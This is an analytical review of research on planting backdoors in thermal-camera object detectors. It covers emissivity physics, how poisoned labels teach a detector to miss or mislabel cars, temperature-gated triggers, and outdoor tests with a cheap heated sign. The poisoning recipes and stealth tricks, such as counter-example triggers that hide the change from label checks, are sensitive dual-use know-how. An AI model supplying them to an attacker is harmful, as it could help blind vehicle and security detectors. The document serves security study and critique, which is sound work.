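# Thermal and infrared markings as backdoor triggers for target detectors

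## What does a thermal camera see, and what is a backdoor in a target detector?

A target detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, with the position and type of each. Most detectors work on ordinary colour photographs, but some work on images from thermal cameras, which record the heat radiation objects give off and so need no light. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) lists security monitoring, driving in the dark and temperature checks during a pandemic among the uses of thermal detection. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) names Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via among the companies that have put thermal cameras on their vehicles. Armies have used thermal cameras for decades to find people and vehicles at night.

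A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a detector during training. The detector works normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the image. Then it makes the mistake the attacker chose, such as missing a car or labelling it a person. Most research on backdoors concerns colour images, where a sticker can serve as the trigger. For a thermal camera, the trigger has to change the heat radiation that reaches the lens, as a warm or cool patch, a coating or a special tape can.

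### Two kinds of infrared

Infrared radiation has a longer wavelength than visible red light. It spans a wide range of wavelengths, and two parts of that range behave so differently that a marking made for one may be useless in the other.

Near infrared lies just beyond red, at wavelengths a little above 0.7 micrometres. Night-vision goggles work in this range. The U.S. Marine Corps training handout *Night Optics and Observation Theory* explains that the goggles collect moonlight and starlight, convert the light into electrons, multiply the electrons thousands of times and direct them onto a phosphor screen. Inside a dark building there is no light to amplify, so the wearer has to switch on a lamp. The weapon-mounted illuminator in the handout emits at 0.82 to 0.85 micrometres, which the naked eye cannot see. With or without the lamp, the picture consists mostly of reflected light, as in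 an ordinary photograph.

Thermal infrared has wavelengths of roughly 3 to 14 micrometres. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Infrared Measurements of Wheeled and Tracked Vehicles* (2011) divides it into a mid-wave band, 3 to 5 micrometres, and a long-wave band, 8 to 12. The limits vary slightly between fields, and the vehicle cameras that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested are of a type that typically covers 8 to 14. Everything above absolute zero emits thermal infrared, so Gade and Moeslund (2014), in *Thermal Cameras and Applications*, describe thermal cameras as passive sensors, which need no lamp. RP Photonics' *Thermal Imaging* describes the near infrared that objects emit at everyday temperatures as negligible, and gives this as the reason night-vision devices are usually unsuitable for measuring heat. Ordinary glass blocks long-wave infrared, so thermal cameras use lenses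 made of materials such as germanium.

American soldiers wear a flag patch so that their own side can recognise them in the dark. According to *Infrared Retroreflective (IR) Flag*, a military product page, the patch is a black plastic film full of tiny prisms, with opaque sand-coloured stars and stripes for contrast. The prisms send light back towards its source, so the patch shines when someone looks at it through night-vision goggles with a near-infrared lamp. A thermal camera sends out no beam for the prisms to return. It would detect a thin piece of plastic at about the temperature of the sleeve underneath, and because plastic and cloth radiate heat about equally well, the flag should nearly vanish in the thermal image.

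The Red Cross had the same problem with paint. *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) reports that a standard red cross on a white background does not show up in thermal images because the red and the white are at the same temperature. The remedy was a tape that strongly reflects heat radiation. Crosses made of this tape and displayed on rooftop flags showed up from an aircraft by day and by night, although smaller crosses were harder to make out and a film of dew dimmed the markings.

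Armies use different markers for different sensors. The U.S. Army describes a vehicle marking system with panels for thermal sights and a Phoenix beacon that emits a continuous infrared signal for night-vision goggles. *Combat Identification Panels*, a 1999 page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes one such panel as a sheet of roughly 60 by 75 centimetres covered with thermal tape, which appears in a thermal sight as a cold spot on the hot vehicle. "Infrared tape" can therefore mean two nearly opposite things, and a claim that some tape could trigger a detector means little unless we know the camera's band.

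### Emissivity and apparent temperature

A strip of tape on a warm vehicle can look cold in a thermal image even if it is no colder than the paint next to it, because it emits less infrared radiation.

Emissivity is the heat radiation a surface emits as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of what a blackbody would emit at the same temperature. A blackbody is an idealised object that absorbs all radiation, reflects none, and emits the maximum possible for its temperature. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command gives the example of a vehicle with an emissivity of 85 percent, which emits 85 percent as much radiation as a blackbody at the same temperature and reflects 15 percent of the radiation arriving from its surroundings.

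A thermal camera receives the sum of the two and cannot tell them apart. The usual practice is to ask what temperature a blackbody would need in order to send out the same total. That figure is the apparent temperature. A simple balance gives it. The power that a blackbody radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Let $e$ be the emissivity, $T$ the real temperature of the surface and $T_{\text{surroundings}}$ the temperature of whatever it reflects. The surface then emits in proportion to $eT^4$ and reflects in proportion to $(1-e)T_{\text{surroundings}}^4$, so

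$$T_{\text{app}}^4 = e\,T^4 + (1-e)\,T_{\text{surroundings}}^4$$

Suppose a painted panel and a strip of tape on it are both at 300 K, a warm 27 °C. Give the paint an emissivity of 0.85 and the tape 0.2. The formula yields the following, with made-up but plausible temperatures for the surroundings:

| What the surfaces reflect | Paint appears at | Tape appears at | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects at 300 K | 300.0 K | 300.0 K | 0 |
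| Cloud at 290 K | 298.6 K | 292.1 K | 6.5 K |
| Clear sky at 250 K | 294.0 K | 262.5 K | 31.5 K |

The tape and its real temperature are the same in every row. The tape stands out only because it reflects something colder than itself, and it disappears in the top row, where it has nothing colder to reflect. This fits Loye's advice to angle the tape towards the sky as much as possible. A heater changes the other term by raising $T$ itself, and if the heated surface has a high emissivity, the surroundings make much less difference.

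The balance ignores the air between surface and camera, which over a long path absorbs radiation and emits some of its own. It also treats the surroundings as having a single temperature, though real surroundings vary. Finally, the fourth-power law describes radiation at all wavelengths together, whereas a camera responds to a limited band, in which the exponent can differ from four. For a camera that covers 8 to 13 micrometres, Yin and colleagues use an exponent of 3.9889 and say that rounding it to 4 has little effect.

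A vehicle's thermal signature outdoors is hard to capture in a formula. Dirt changes the vehicle's emissivity; sun, wind and the last half hour of driving change its temperature; and nearby trees and buildings change what it reflects. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command cites an estimate by the Army's night-vision directorate that fully describing one vehicle's thermal signature would take about 18 million tests. A thermal marking's appearance also varies, which adds to the variation in the vehicle's own signature.

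### What a detector does with the picture

In the vehicle cameras that Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe, an array of tiny heat sensors converts radiation into one intensity value per pixel, on a raw scale that runs up to about 16,000 or 65,000. The camera periodically recalibrates its pixels against one another (non-uniformity correction), and its software then maps the raw scale to 256 brightness levels in a way that depends on the scene (equalisation). The detector usually receives this 256-level image.

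For each object it finds, the detector returns a rectangular box around the object, a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. The user can discard doubtful detections by setting a minimum score.

Detectors learn all this from examples. People go through thousands of images, draw a box around each object and write down its class. During training, the detector processes an image, an algorithm measures how far its output is from the human labels, and the algorithm then nudges the detector's internal numbers, its weights, to make the error smaller. For YOLO v5, the detector that Yin and colleagues mainly studied, the error has three parts:

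$$L = \alpha L_{\text{cls}} + \beta L_{\text{conf}} + \gamma L_{B}$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ penalises a wrong class, $L_{\text{conf}}$ a wrong prediction of whether an object is present, and $L_B$ a badly placed box. The Greek letters set the weight of each term. Training reduces the total loss without checking whether the labels are correct.

Developers rarely train thermal detectors from scratch. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, they commonly take a detector that someone has already trained on a large collection of colour photographs and continue its training on a smaller set of thermal images. Much of the finished detector therefore comes from people its users don't know.

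Testers grade a detector by measuring how well each predicted box overlaps a box drawn by a human. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, so the overlap is 0.67. A prediction counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap reaches a fixed threshold, commonly 0.5.

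One number then sums up the whole test. For each class, testers rank the detector's boxes from most to least confident and go down the list. At each correct box they note the precision so far, meaning the share of boxes up to that point that were correct. They average these values over all the real objects in the test, and an object that the detector never found contributes zero. Say there are three cars and the detector returns four boxes, of which the third is wrong. The precisions at the correct boxes are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average is 0.92. The mean of these averages over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. (Software packages differ in how they smooth the curve, but the idea is the same.)

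Detectors rarely score perfectly even when nobody has tampered with them. Yin and colleagues trained three unpoisoned detectors on a public set of 13,460 thermal street images from the camera maker FLIR. YOLO v5 scored 82.5 percent on cars and 79.1 percent on people. Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes candidate regions and then classifies them, scored 71.6 percent on cars and 51.7 percent on people.

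### Backdoors and evasion patches

Data poisoning means altering part of a model's training data to change what it learns. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard method to an experiment known as BadNets, in which researchers stamped a small square on a few training images and gave those images false labels. The model learned to link the square with the false label in the same way that it learned everything else, and its accuracy on images without the square barely changed. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker alters.

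An attacker can falsify a detector's training label by changing the class, so that a marked car counts as a person, or by deleting the label, so that the car counts as empty road. Abbasi and colleagues describe subtler attacks, some of which leave every label correct, while others skip the data and tamper directly with the weights of a finished model. All of these attacks require access to the data, training or model before the detector reaches the user. According to Yin and colleagues, that access is easiest to get when a company outsources training, uses ready-made models from elsewhere, or trains on data of unknown origin.

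An evasion patch needs no such access, because it is a pattern that fools a detector whose training nobody tampered with. The attacker looks for a weakness the detector already has, often by trying many patterns in software, and then builds the one that works. Bhupathiraju and colleagues review several evasion attacks on thermal person detectors, in which researchers hid people with infrared materials in clothing, with heat bulbs, or with hot and cold patches on the body.

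People often confuse backdoors with evasion attacks, since in both cases someone sticks an object on a target and the detector fails. But the patch in an evasion attack has to exploit flaws the detector already has, which determine what it looks like. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and the detector learns to respond to it during training, so the trigger can be as plain as an evenly warm rectangle. However, the attacker has to get access to the training data, perhaps months ahead, and then get a matching object in front of the camera.

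The distinction also limits what an experiment can prove. A successful evasion patch is good evidence that a thermal pattern can survive passing through air, lens and camera software, but it is no evidence that a detector would learn that pattern as a trigger. A hot plate that covers part of a car may cause even an unpoisoned detector to miss the car, and a tester could wrongly blame a backdoor for that failure. Testers can check for this by showing the same marked cars to an unpoisoned detector.

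### Why heat gives a trigger less to work with

A visible sticker can differ from its background in three colour channels and can carry fine detail, whereas a thermal image has only one channel. Yin and colleagues show that colour-based triggers turn into grey patterns in thermal images and lose the intricate texture that made them distinctive.

Thermal images also have less distinct edges. Heat spreads sideways through a material, so a warm patch on cool metal tends to fade out at the border. Lens blur grows with wavelength, and thermal wavelengths are more than ten times those of visible light. The sensors are also coarse. The camera in the outdoor tests by Yin and colleagues had 384 by 288 sensing elements, or about 110,000, while a phone camera has millions.

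The attacker can therefore vary only a trigger's brightness, size, rough shape and position. Ordinary vehicles already have warm and cool patches, such as exhausts, tyres, radiators and sunlit panels, and a very simple trigger could resemble one of them by accident. But the eye cannot see a change in temperature, so the attacker can switch a trigger on and off without changing how it looks. The heated sign built by Yin and colleagues relies on this.

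### Two numbers for judging a backdoor

An attacker wants the backdoor to work when the trigger is present and to stay unnoticed when the trigger is absent. Researchers measure each goal with a separate metric.

The attack success rate is the share of marked objects that the detector misses or mislabels as intended, roughly as Abbasi and colleagues define it for detectors. Yin and colleagues count only the cars that the poisoned detector correctly finds without the marking, and measure how many of those it gets wrong with the marking. If the attack is meant to make cars disappear, it succeeds when no box overlaps the car enough. If it is meant to make the detector label cars as people, the detector must still place a box properly on the car and label it a person.

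The clean accuracy change is the poisoned detector's accuracy on unmarked images, normally measured as mAP, minus that of an unpoisoned detector. A negative value means the poisoning reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and the smaller the drop, the harder it is for a user to notice.

In a hypothetical test set of 500 cars, a poisoned detector finds 400 when the cars are unmarked. When those 400 are marked, it misses 380, so the attack success rate is 380 out of 400, or 95 percent. The definition excludes the other 100 cars, which the detector missed even without markings, because counting them as successes would inflate the rate. An unpoisoned detector might also find those 400 cars when they are unmarked but miss 60 of them once they are marked, merely because the markings cover part of the car. In that case, as many as 15 of the 95 percentage points may have nothing to do with the backdoor.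 The formula doesn't subtract this effect, so a reported rate is easier to interpret when the researchers also publish the unpoisoned detector's result on the same marked images.

In the same imaginary test, the unpoisoned detector has an mAP of 82.5 percent on unmarked images and the poisoned one has 80.8 percent, a clean accuracy change of −1.7 percentage points. A buyer who ran only the ordinary test would see a score of 80.8 percent, with no second detector to compare it to. Even two training runs on clean data can easily differ by about 1.7 points.

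## How is a detector trained to react to a warm or cool patch?

When Yin and colleagues published their experiments on backdoors in thermal detectors in 2024, they knew of no earlier study, and most of the direct evidence still comes from their work. They first pasted grey blocks into existing thermal images on a computer, then tested a heated sign outdoors. The computer experiments show what a detector can learn from poisoned data, but not whether a real warm object would look enough like the pasted block to trigger the backdoor.

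In these experiments, the attacker can alter only part of the training data, not the developer's training software, settings or loss function. The attacker could be a contractor who supplies a few thousand of a company's labelled images and never sees the finished detector.

### Altering the images and the labels

To poison an image, the attacker pastes in the trigger and then falsifies the label of the object it is meant to affect. Since a thermal image records only brightness, the trigger is a block of a single grey level, from 0 (black, the coldest thing in view) to 255 (white, the hottest). By default, Yin and colleagues used level 192, poisoned 20 percent of the data and centred the block in the car's bounding box, making each side a fifth as long as the box's. A box 100 pixels wide and 50 high would therefore get a block 20 pixels wide and 10 high.

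The block stands in for a warm or cool object, so the researchers needed to know what temperature each grey level represents. They measured temperatures at points of different brightness in several images and fitted a straight line between brightness and the fourth power of temperature. They also looked at some ordinary materials. They wanted a trigger whose appearance could change, and an electric heater can produce many appearances in a thermal image, whereas a cotton sheet and a plastic sheet each had only one.

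Changing a marked car's class corrupts a different part of the detector's loss than deleting its label does. If the attacker changes "car" to "person", this corrupts the classification term, $L_{\text{cls}}$. The label's box is still correct, so the detector still learns to locate the car accurately, but it learns to classify the car as a person when the patch is present.

If the attacker deletes the label, the damage is in the confidence term, $L_{\text{conf}}$. For each possible box, this term compares the detector's confidence $f$, between 0 and 1, with a target $l$, which is 1 if the labels put an object there and 0 if they don't:

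$$-\,l\log f-(1-l)\log(1-f)$$

Suppose the detector is 90 percent confident that it has found a car. With the correct label, $l=1$ and the loss is 0.11. After the attacker deletes the label, $l=0$ and the loss for the same correct prediction is 2.30, about 22 times as much. Training then lowers the confidence. Most cars in the data have no patch and keep their labels, so the easiest way to reduce the total loss is to lower the confidence only where a patch appears. The class and box terms no longer apply to that car because it has no labeled class or box.

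### One car, or every car nearby

The simpler version of the attack uses an object-affecting trigger, which changes the result only for the object that carries it. The attacker pastes the block onto one car and falsifies that car's label. Other cars in the same image keep their correct labels, so the detector learns to detect them normally.

A range-affecting trigger changes the result for all objects of a class within a set distance of it in the image. The attacker pastes a narrow upright strip somewhere in the scene and falsifies the label of every car within that distance. Yin and colleagues mostly used a radius of 150 pixels, which covers more ground far from the camera than close to it.

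The design of YOLO detectors allows a strip to affect the detection of a car it doesn't touch. YOLO v5 divides each image into grids, usually of 20 by 20, 40 by 40 and 80 by 80 cells, and predicts three boxes in each cell, or 25,200 in all. It then discards nearly all of them. Each cell's prediction uses information from an area much wider than the cell, because the network's layers repeatedly combine each point with its neighbours. This normally helps, because a road or a wheel next to a cell is a clue to what the cell contains. A poisoned detector can learn to use a warm strip as a clue in the same way.

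In one of the object-affecting tests, Yin and colleagues moved the patch step by step from the centre of the car's box to its upper left corner, and finally outside the box, resting on the left end of its top edge. The success rate stayed between 96.9 and 98.1 percent. Clean accuracy fell most when the patch was outside the box, by 11.3 percentage points for people and 5.2 for cars.

Cars near the edge of the circle were harder to affect, so Yin and colleagues tested the backdoor on a smaller circle than they had used in training. A small training circle lowered the success rate because it contained few cars to poison. Enlarging the radius to 250 pixels also weakened the attack, and it made the detector much worse on clean images. This is probably because many of the falsely labelled cars were now so far from the strip that the detector could hardly connect the two, so training on them was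 like training on ordinary cars with wrong labels.

The strip also had to be tall enough to avoid a large loss of clean accuracy. It was 6 pixels wide in every test. Heights of 80 and 100 pixels gave success rates above 96 percent and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. A height of 10 pixels still gave a success rate of 91.5 percent, but it lowered clean accuracy on people by 19.9 points. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the number of grid cells the strip occupies. In a 640-pixel image, a 100-pixel strip crosses about 13 rows of the finest grid, while a 10-pixel strip crosses two or three.

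Experiments on colour photographs also suggest that a trigger's influence fades with distance. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) poisoned DETR, a detector whose layers compare every part of the image with every other part. They pasted a patch into the top left corner of the training images and relabelled all the objects as people. When they moved the patch to 144 positions across the image, the average success rate was about 4 percent. Within a small area around the original corner, it was 12.8 percent for a 10-pixel patch and 51.3 percent for a 50-pixel one. The detector had learned a trigger tied to one place, even though it was built to use the whole image. Liu and colleagues solved this by varying the trigger's position, size and viewing angle during training. Their test moved the patch around the frame and did not measure its distance from a particular object, so it is only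 indirect evidence about the thermal strip.

### How much poison, and what does it cost?

Yin and colleagues ran the attacks on two sets of thermal street images, the FLIR set and one from the University of Tokyo. They trained YOLO v5, YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and chose YOLO v3 because developers have used it in autonomous vehicles.

Poisoning a small share of the training data was enough. With an object-affecting trigger, the success rate was 52.83 percent when 1 percent of the data was poisoned, 85.33 percent at 2 percent and 92.50 percent at 5 percent. In a training set of 10,000 images, going from 1 to 2 percent would take about 100 extra poisoned images. Poisoning more than 5 percent can add little, but most of the other experiments used 20 percent, so their high success rates depend on an attacker with extensive access to the data.

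The success rate depended more on the detector than on which of the two kinds of trigger was used. On the FLIR images, the attacks succeeded about 97 percent of the time against YOLO v5 and 84 to 90 percent against Faster R-CNN. Yin and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN proposes many candidate regions at several scales, and that these interfere with its ability to pick out the trigger. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

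The patch's size had almost no effect on the success rate and a very large effect on everything else. The table gives the object-affecting results, with patch size as a share of the area of the car's box:

| Patch area | Success rate | Clean accuracy change, people | Clean accuracy change, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 97.98% | −0.6 points | −0.9 points |
| 12% | 97.52% | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| 8% | 97.05% | −1.5 | −1.8 |
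| 4% (default) | 97.87% | −5.6 | −3.4 |
| 2% | 97.85% | −17.5 | −8.2 |
| 1% | 98.09% | −36.0 | −19.6 |

The smallest patch gives the highest success rate, but the detector trained on it loses 36 points of accuracy on people and would fail any ordinary acceptance test. The detector probably also reacts to cars without a patch, because a tiny grey block looks too much like the warm spots cars already have. This would explain why accuracy fell further on people than on cars, even though the attack was aimed at cars, since every unmarked car that the detector calls a person is a false detection of a person. The success rate leaves out these errors because it counts only cars that the detector gets right when they are unmarked.

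The smaller differences in the table deserve less weight. In another experiment by the same team, an object-affecting backdoor lowered scores by only 0.1 points on people and 0.9 on cars, compared with 5.6 and 3.4 in the default row above. Different settings or chance variation in training could explain a gap of that size but could hardly explain a loss of 36 points.

Brightness involves a similar trade-off. A mid-grey patch reduced clean accuracy more than a bright or dark one, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its weak contrast with the car. A thermal trigger therefore has to stand out by being large or clearly hotter or colder than its surroundings.

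### Triggers borrowed from colour images

To find out whether thermal detectors need triggers of their own, Yin and colleagues took the triggers and methods of BadDet, an attack that Chan and colleagues published in 2022 for colour images, and applied them to thermal images with the same share of poisoned data:

| Attack | BadDet success | Heat trigger success | BadDet clean change, cars | Heat trigger clean change, cars |
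|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marked car becomes a person | 29.72% | 97.09% | −1.8 points | −0.9 points |
| One marked car disappears | 45.35% | 98.54% | −0.9 | −5.0 |
| Cars in range become people | 12.65% | 97.44% | −51.0 | −0.9 |
| Cars in range disappear | 1.47% | 95.66% | −54.5 | −0.6 |

The lower two rows are not a fair comparison, because the team followed BadDet's original design and set its range to the whole image, while their own attack used a radius of 150 pixels. They had already found that a large radius ruins a detector, and the unlimited one did so here. The upper two rows are more informative. A pattern designed for colour loses much of its distinctiveness when it turns grey, which may explain the success rate of 30 to 45 percent. However, the experiment replaced the whole method along with the pattern, so the loss of colour may not account for all of the difference.

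### Do the success rates mean what they seem to mean?

A detector can return more than one box for the same object, so it might label a marked car "person" in one box and "car" in another. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in colour images by repeating BadDet's relabelling attack on traffic signs, with a blue square as the trigger. Faster R-CNN gave the false label to 95.7 percent of the marked signs but also gave the correct label to 85.7 percent of them. YOLO v5 gave the false label to 96.6 percent of the signs and the correct label to only 3.1 percent.

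Neither metric that Yin and colleagues report is meant to count such leftover boxes. If thermal detectors behave like the ones in the traffic sign experiment, the relabelling rate of about 97 percent on YOLO v5 is probably sound. The rates for Faster R-CNN are more doubtful, since the detector may also have kept a "car" box for many of the cars it labelled as people.

Dunnett and colleagues also tested a disappearance attack, which deletes labels, and it worked poorly on three of their four detectors. With the trigger in a fixed position, YOLO v5 missed 65 percent of marked signs and Faster R-CNN missed about 4 percent. With the trigger in random positions, YOLO v5 missed only 17 percent. Poisoning more of the data either failed to help or badly damaged clean accuracy. The exception was DINO, which missed 94 percent of marked signs when the trigger's position was fixed. They concluded that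 altering data is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. They got above 90 percent on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN only by adding a penalty to the loss formula, which requires control over the training.

Yet in the thermal experiments, deleting labels made 95 to 98 percent of the cars disappear, without any change to the training procedure. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The sides of the thermal patch were a fifth as long as those of the car's box, whereas the blue square measured a tenth of the sign's shorter side and never more than 24 pixels. The thermal attack targeted only cars, and the other targeted every kind of sign. The lack of detail in thermal images may also help the attacker, because a crisp uniform rectangle is rare in them. Nobody has isolated these factors, so the thermal disappearance results are less secure than the high percentages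 make them seem.

A pasted rectangle also has perfectly even brightness and sharp edges, which real heat rarely produces, and the digital tests used the same kind of block in training and testing. Results on colour images suggest that such tests can overstate how well a physical trigger would work. When Dunnett and colleagues showed their poisoned YOLO v5 detectors photographs of real signs with a real blue square, the success rate fell from 97 to 82 percent for relabelling and from 65 to 36 percent for deletion.

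### Making the trigger depend on temperature

A real trigger would seldom be at exactly the temperature the attacker planned, so Yin and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on patches of one brightness would respond to patches of another. They trained six detectors, each with a patch at a different grey level (0, 64, 128, 160, 192 and 255), and tested each detector on patches at all six levels. Detectors trained at some levels responded better to the other levels than the rest did, and the team notes that an attacker could choose those training levels. They ran a similar test on the patch's position in the car's bounding box.

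The same tendency is an obstacle to temperature gating, which means training a backdoor to activate only when the trigger is within a chosen temperature range. A marking with such a trigger could stay on a vehicle permanently and have no effect until someone heated it. In the digital version, Yin and colleagues divided the grey scale into four ranges, from 0–63 for the coldest patches to 192–255 for the hottest, and trained each detector to respond to one range.

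The researchers first poisoned the data only with patches from the chosen range, but patches outside the range still triggered the backdoor more than half the time. The training data contained cars without patches, with correct labels, and cars with, say, bright patches and false labels. A rule such as "an even rectangle on a car means there is no car" fits all of these examples, and so does a rule about bright rectangles in particular. Nothing in the data favoured the narrower rule, so the detector was not trained to recognise where the range ended.

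The remedy was to add counter-example triggers, which are patches outside the chosen range, pasted into training images that keep their correct labels. The broad rule now raises the loss, because ignoring a car with a dark patch contradicts the label. The detector can fit both kinds of example only by taking the patch's brightness into account. With counter-examples, the success rate outside the range fell to between about 5 and 22 percent. Some of the remaining misses may be unrelated to the backdoor, since a patch can obscure part of a car.

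Restricting the trigger to a temperature range reduced accuracy only slightly. One detector was trained to miss cars when the patch was in the hottest range, and the attack had a success rate of 95.41 percent within that range. The detector scored 78.3 percent on unmarked people and 81.7 percent on unmarked cars, both 0.8 points below the unpoisoned detector. The attacker has to alter additional images, but their labels are correct, so checking only the labels would not reveal the changes.

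With the range-affecting trigger, temperature can control how far the effect extends. In one digital demonstration, a black strip affected cars within 80 pixels and a white strip affected cars within 160. Training images with a black strip had false labels only within the 80-pixel range, while those with a white strip had them throughout the 160-pixel range, so the detector had to learn to link the strip's brightness to the range of the effect.

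### Drift and accidental firing

Gating makes a trigger more selective but more fragile. An ungated trigger tolerates changes in temperature because the detector has learned a loose rule about patches. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on colour images in which the attacker deliberately loosens the rule by training with varied triggers, so that the backdoor still works when the trigger's size, rotation or lighting changes. But a loose rule may also make the detector react to things the attacker never intended, such as a sunlit panel or a warm bonnet. The losses in clean accuracy with small and mid-grey patches suggest that this does happen. Each accidental activation makes the backdoor easier to discover, because the detector fails on a car that nobody marked.

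A gated trigger should cause fewer accidents, but it stops working if its brightness leaves the range. A change in the heater's temperature is only one way for this to happen. Yin and colleagues found that nearly every image in their data used the full grey scale, with the coldest point in the scene at 0 and the hottest at 255. If brightness rises in a straight line with the fourth power of temperature between those two points, then

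$$p = 255\,\frac{T^4-T_{\min}^4}{T_{\max}^4-T_{\min}^4}$$

where $p$ is the grey level, $T$ the apparent temperature of the patch in kelvin, and $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$ the lowest and highest apparent temperatures in view. Take a patch at 37 °C in a scene that runs from 10 to 40 °C. Its grey level is 226, well inside the hottest range. Then a lorry with a 60 °C exhaust drives into view. The patch is as warm as before, but its grey level drops to 122, and a backdoor with a gate at 192 to 255 would probably stay silent.

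Real cameras convert heat into brightness in more complicated ways, so the exact numbers in the example matter little. The example shows that a gate trained on pasted grey blocks responds to brightness, which follows temperature only if the rest of the scene stays similar. The straight line that the team fitted to its measurements can therefore hold only for scenes with similar extremes. An attacker who wanted a reliable gate would have to control the background as well as the heater, or settle for a wide range and accept more accidental activations.

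### What has followed

Few people have taken the subject further in the two years since. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) reviews thirteen studies of attacks that involve heat, three of which concern thermal cameras. Two of those are evasion attacks and the third exploits the camera's own processing. None of the three involves a backdoor. This is only weak evidence that nobody has studied thermal backdoors since, because the survey is selective and Aaryan and Zhou assume from the start that a physical attacker cannot alter the detector's weights.

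The closest successor, *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), attacks a segmentation model rather than a detector. The model uses a colour image and a thermal image of the same scene to assign a class to every pixel. The trigger has two matching parts. In the colour image, it is a texture optimised by software to resemble the false class. In the thermal image, it is a black-and-white checkerboard of 8 by 8 squares, because a complicated heat pattern would be hard to make with simple heating or cooling materials. All the tests were digital.

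Jiao and colleagues measured success as the share of the marked object's pixels that received the false class. On one set of street scenes, this share was 68.5 percent with 1 percent of the data poisoned, 77.1 percent with 2 percent and 86.6 percent with 5 percent, and then levelled off. The rise is gentler than in the earlier thermal experiments, where the success rate started lower and ended higher, although the two rates measure different things. When shown the trigger, an unpoisoned model gave the false class to only 9 percent of the pixels, so most of the effect came from training rather than from the pattern itself.

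Jiao and colleagues found that finer checkerboards in the thermal image brought no improvement, and the finest, of 35 by 35 squares, did slightly worse than the coarse one. When they made the two parts of the trigger transparent to different degrees, the texture in the colour image mattered most. A model given both images apparently learns mainly from the one with more detail, so the high success rate is poor evidence that a warm patch alone would have worked.

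## What happened when a heated sign was tested outdoors?

For the outdoor tests, Yin and colleagues made a trigger by hiding an electric heater behind a signboard. They say the device cost less than five US dollars.

### The camera and the two sites

The team used one camera, which they call the HTI-301. It is apparently the HT-301, a 40-gram attachment for Android phones that costs €990 on Alphaomega Electronics' shop page, *AO-HT-301 CÁMARA TÉRMICA*. Another seller, Oasis Scientific, describes the sensor as uncooled, meaning it works without a built-in refrigerator. The camera covers 8 to 14 micrometres, records 25 frames a second and measures temperature to within 3 °C or 3 percent.

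To test the object-affecting trigger, Yin and colleagues mounted the camera on a vehicle and drove the same route through a parking lot with and without the sign, which they placed next to randomly chosen cars. In most of the digital tests, the grey block was in the middle of the car's bounding box, so the outdoor setup was closer to the digital test in which the block was just outside the box.

For the range-affecting trigger, the camera stood at the side of the road, in the parking lot and at a traffic intersection. The sign stayed in one place and at one viewing angle, and the camera was also fixed, so the sign must have occupied the same part of the picture in every frame of a recording. A detector can then learn a trigger tied to that position, as in the colour-image experiments by Liu and colleagues, and the outdoor test would not have revealed this dependence.

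The team collected 788 unmarked and 472 marked frames for one type of trigger, and 800 unmarked and 488 marked frames for the other. The air was 30 to 32 °C, and the sign was either 26.6 °C or 36.8 °C.

The lower of those temperatures, 26.6 °C, is more than 3 °C below the air temperature. A heater cannot cause that, and Yin and colleagues do not explain it. The board may have come from somewhere cooler shortly before filming, or the figure may be an apparent temperature. A board at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.92 would appear to be at 26.7 °C if it reflected only clear sky at 250 K. An upright board also reflects the ground and nearby cars, which would reduce the effect, but the camera's measurement error could account for much of the remaining difference. So it is unclear whether 26.6 °C is the sign's reading with its heater off, the state an attacker would most want to know about.

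### How often the sign worked

The object-affecting attacks included making the detector miss cars and making it label them as people. They succeeded in 95.65 to 98.38 percent of cases when the sign was in the temperature range that the detector had learned to react to, and in 5.80 to 9.42 percent at the other temperature.

With the range-affecting trigger, the sign's temperature determined how far the effect reached, as the strip's brightness had in the digital demonstration. Yin and colleagues report an average success rate above 96 percent in the outdoor tests at the two sites.

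The difference in results between the two temperatures is the most convincing part of the experiment. The board hides just as much of a car when it is cool as when it is warm, so hiding part of the car could explain only a small share of the successes. The backdoor may not explain the whole difference, though, because a warm, bright board may confuse even an unpoisoned detector more than a cool, dull one does.

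The outdoor rates are also surprisingly close to the digital ones, without the drop that Dunnett and colleagues found when they moved from pasted squares to real ones on traffic signs. A likely reason is that the outdoor detectors were trained on images of the real sign, whereas the traffic sign detectors were trained with pasted squares only. If so, the experiment shows that a detector can learn a real heated sign from footage of that sign, but not whether a detector poisoned with grey blocks would react to a heated sign absent from its training data. That matters to an attacker who can edit a company's images but cannot film in its streets.

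### The formula for temperature and brightness

The line that Yin and colleagues fitted to their temperature measurements, in order to choose realistic grey blocks, has this formula:

$$p = 0.00014221\,T^4 - 15.476$$

Here $p$ is the grey level and $T$ the temperature. With $T$ in kelvin, as in the law of radiation, the formula gives the cool sign a grey level of about 1.15 million. It produces sensible values only if $T$ is in degrees Celsius:

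| Temperature | Grey level from the formula |
|---|---|
| 18.2 °C | 0 (black) |
| 26.6 °C (cool sign) | 56 |
| 30 °C (lower limit of the air temperature) | 100 |
| 32 °C (upper limit of the air temperature) | 134 |
| 36.8 °C (warm sign) | 245 |
| 37.1 °C | 255 (white) |
| 40 °C | 349, which is off the scale |

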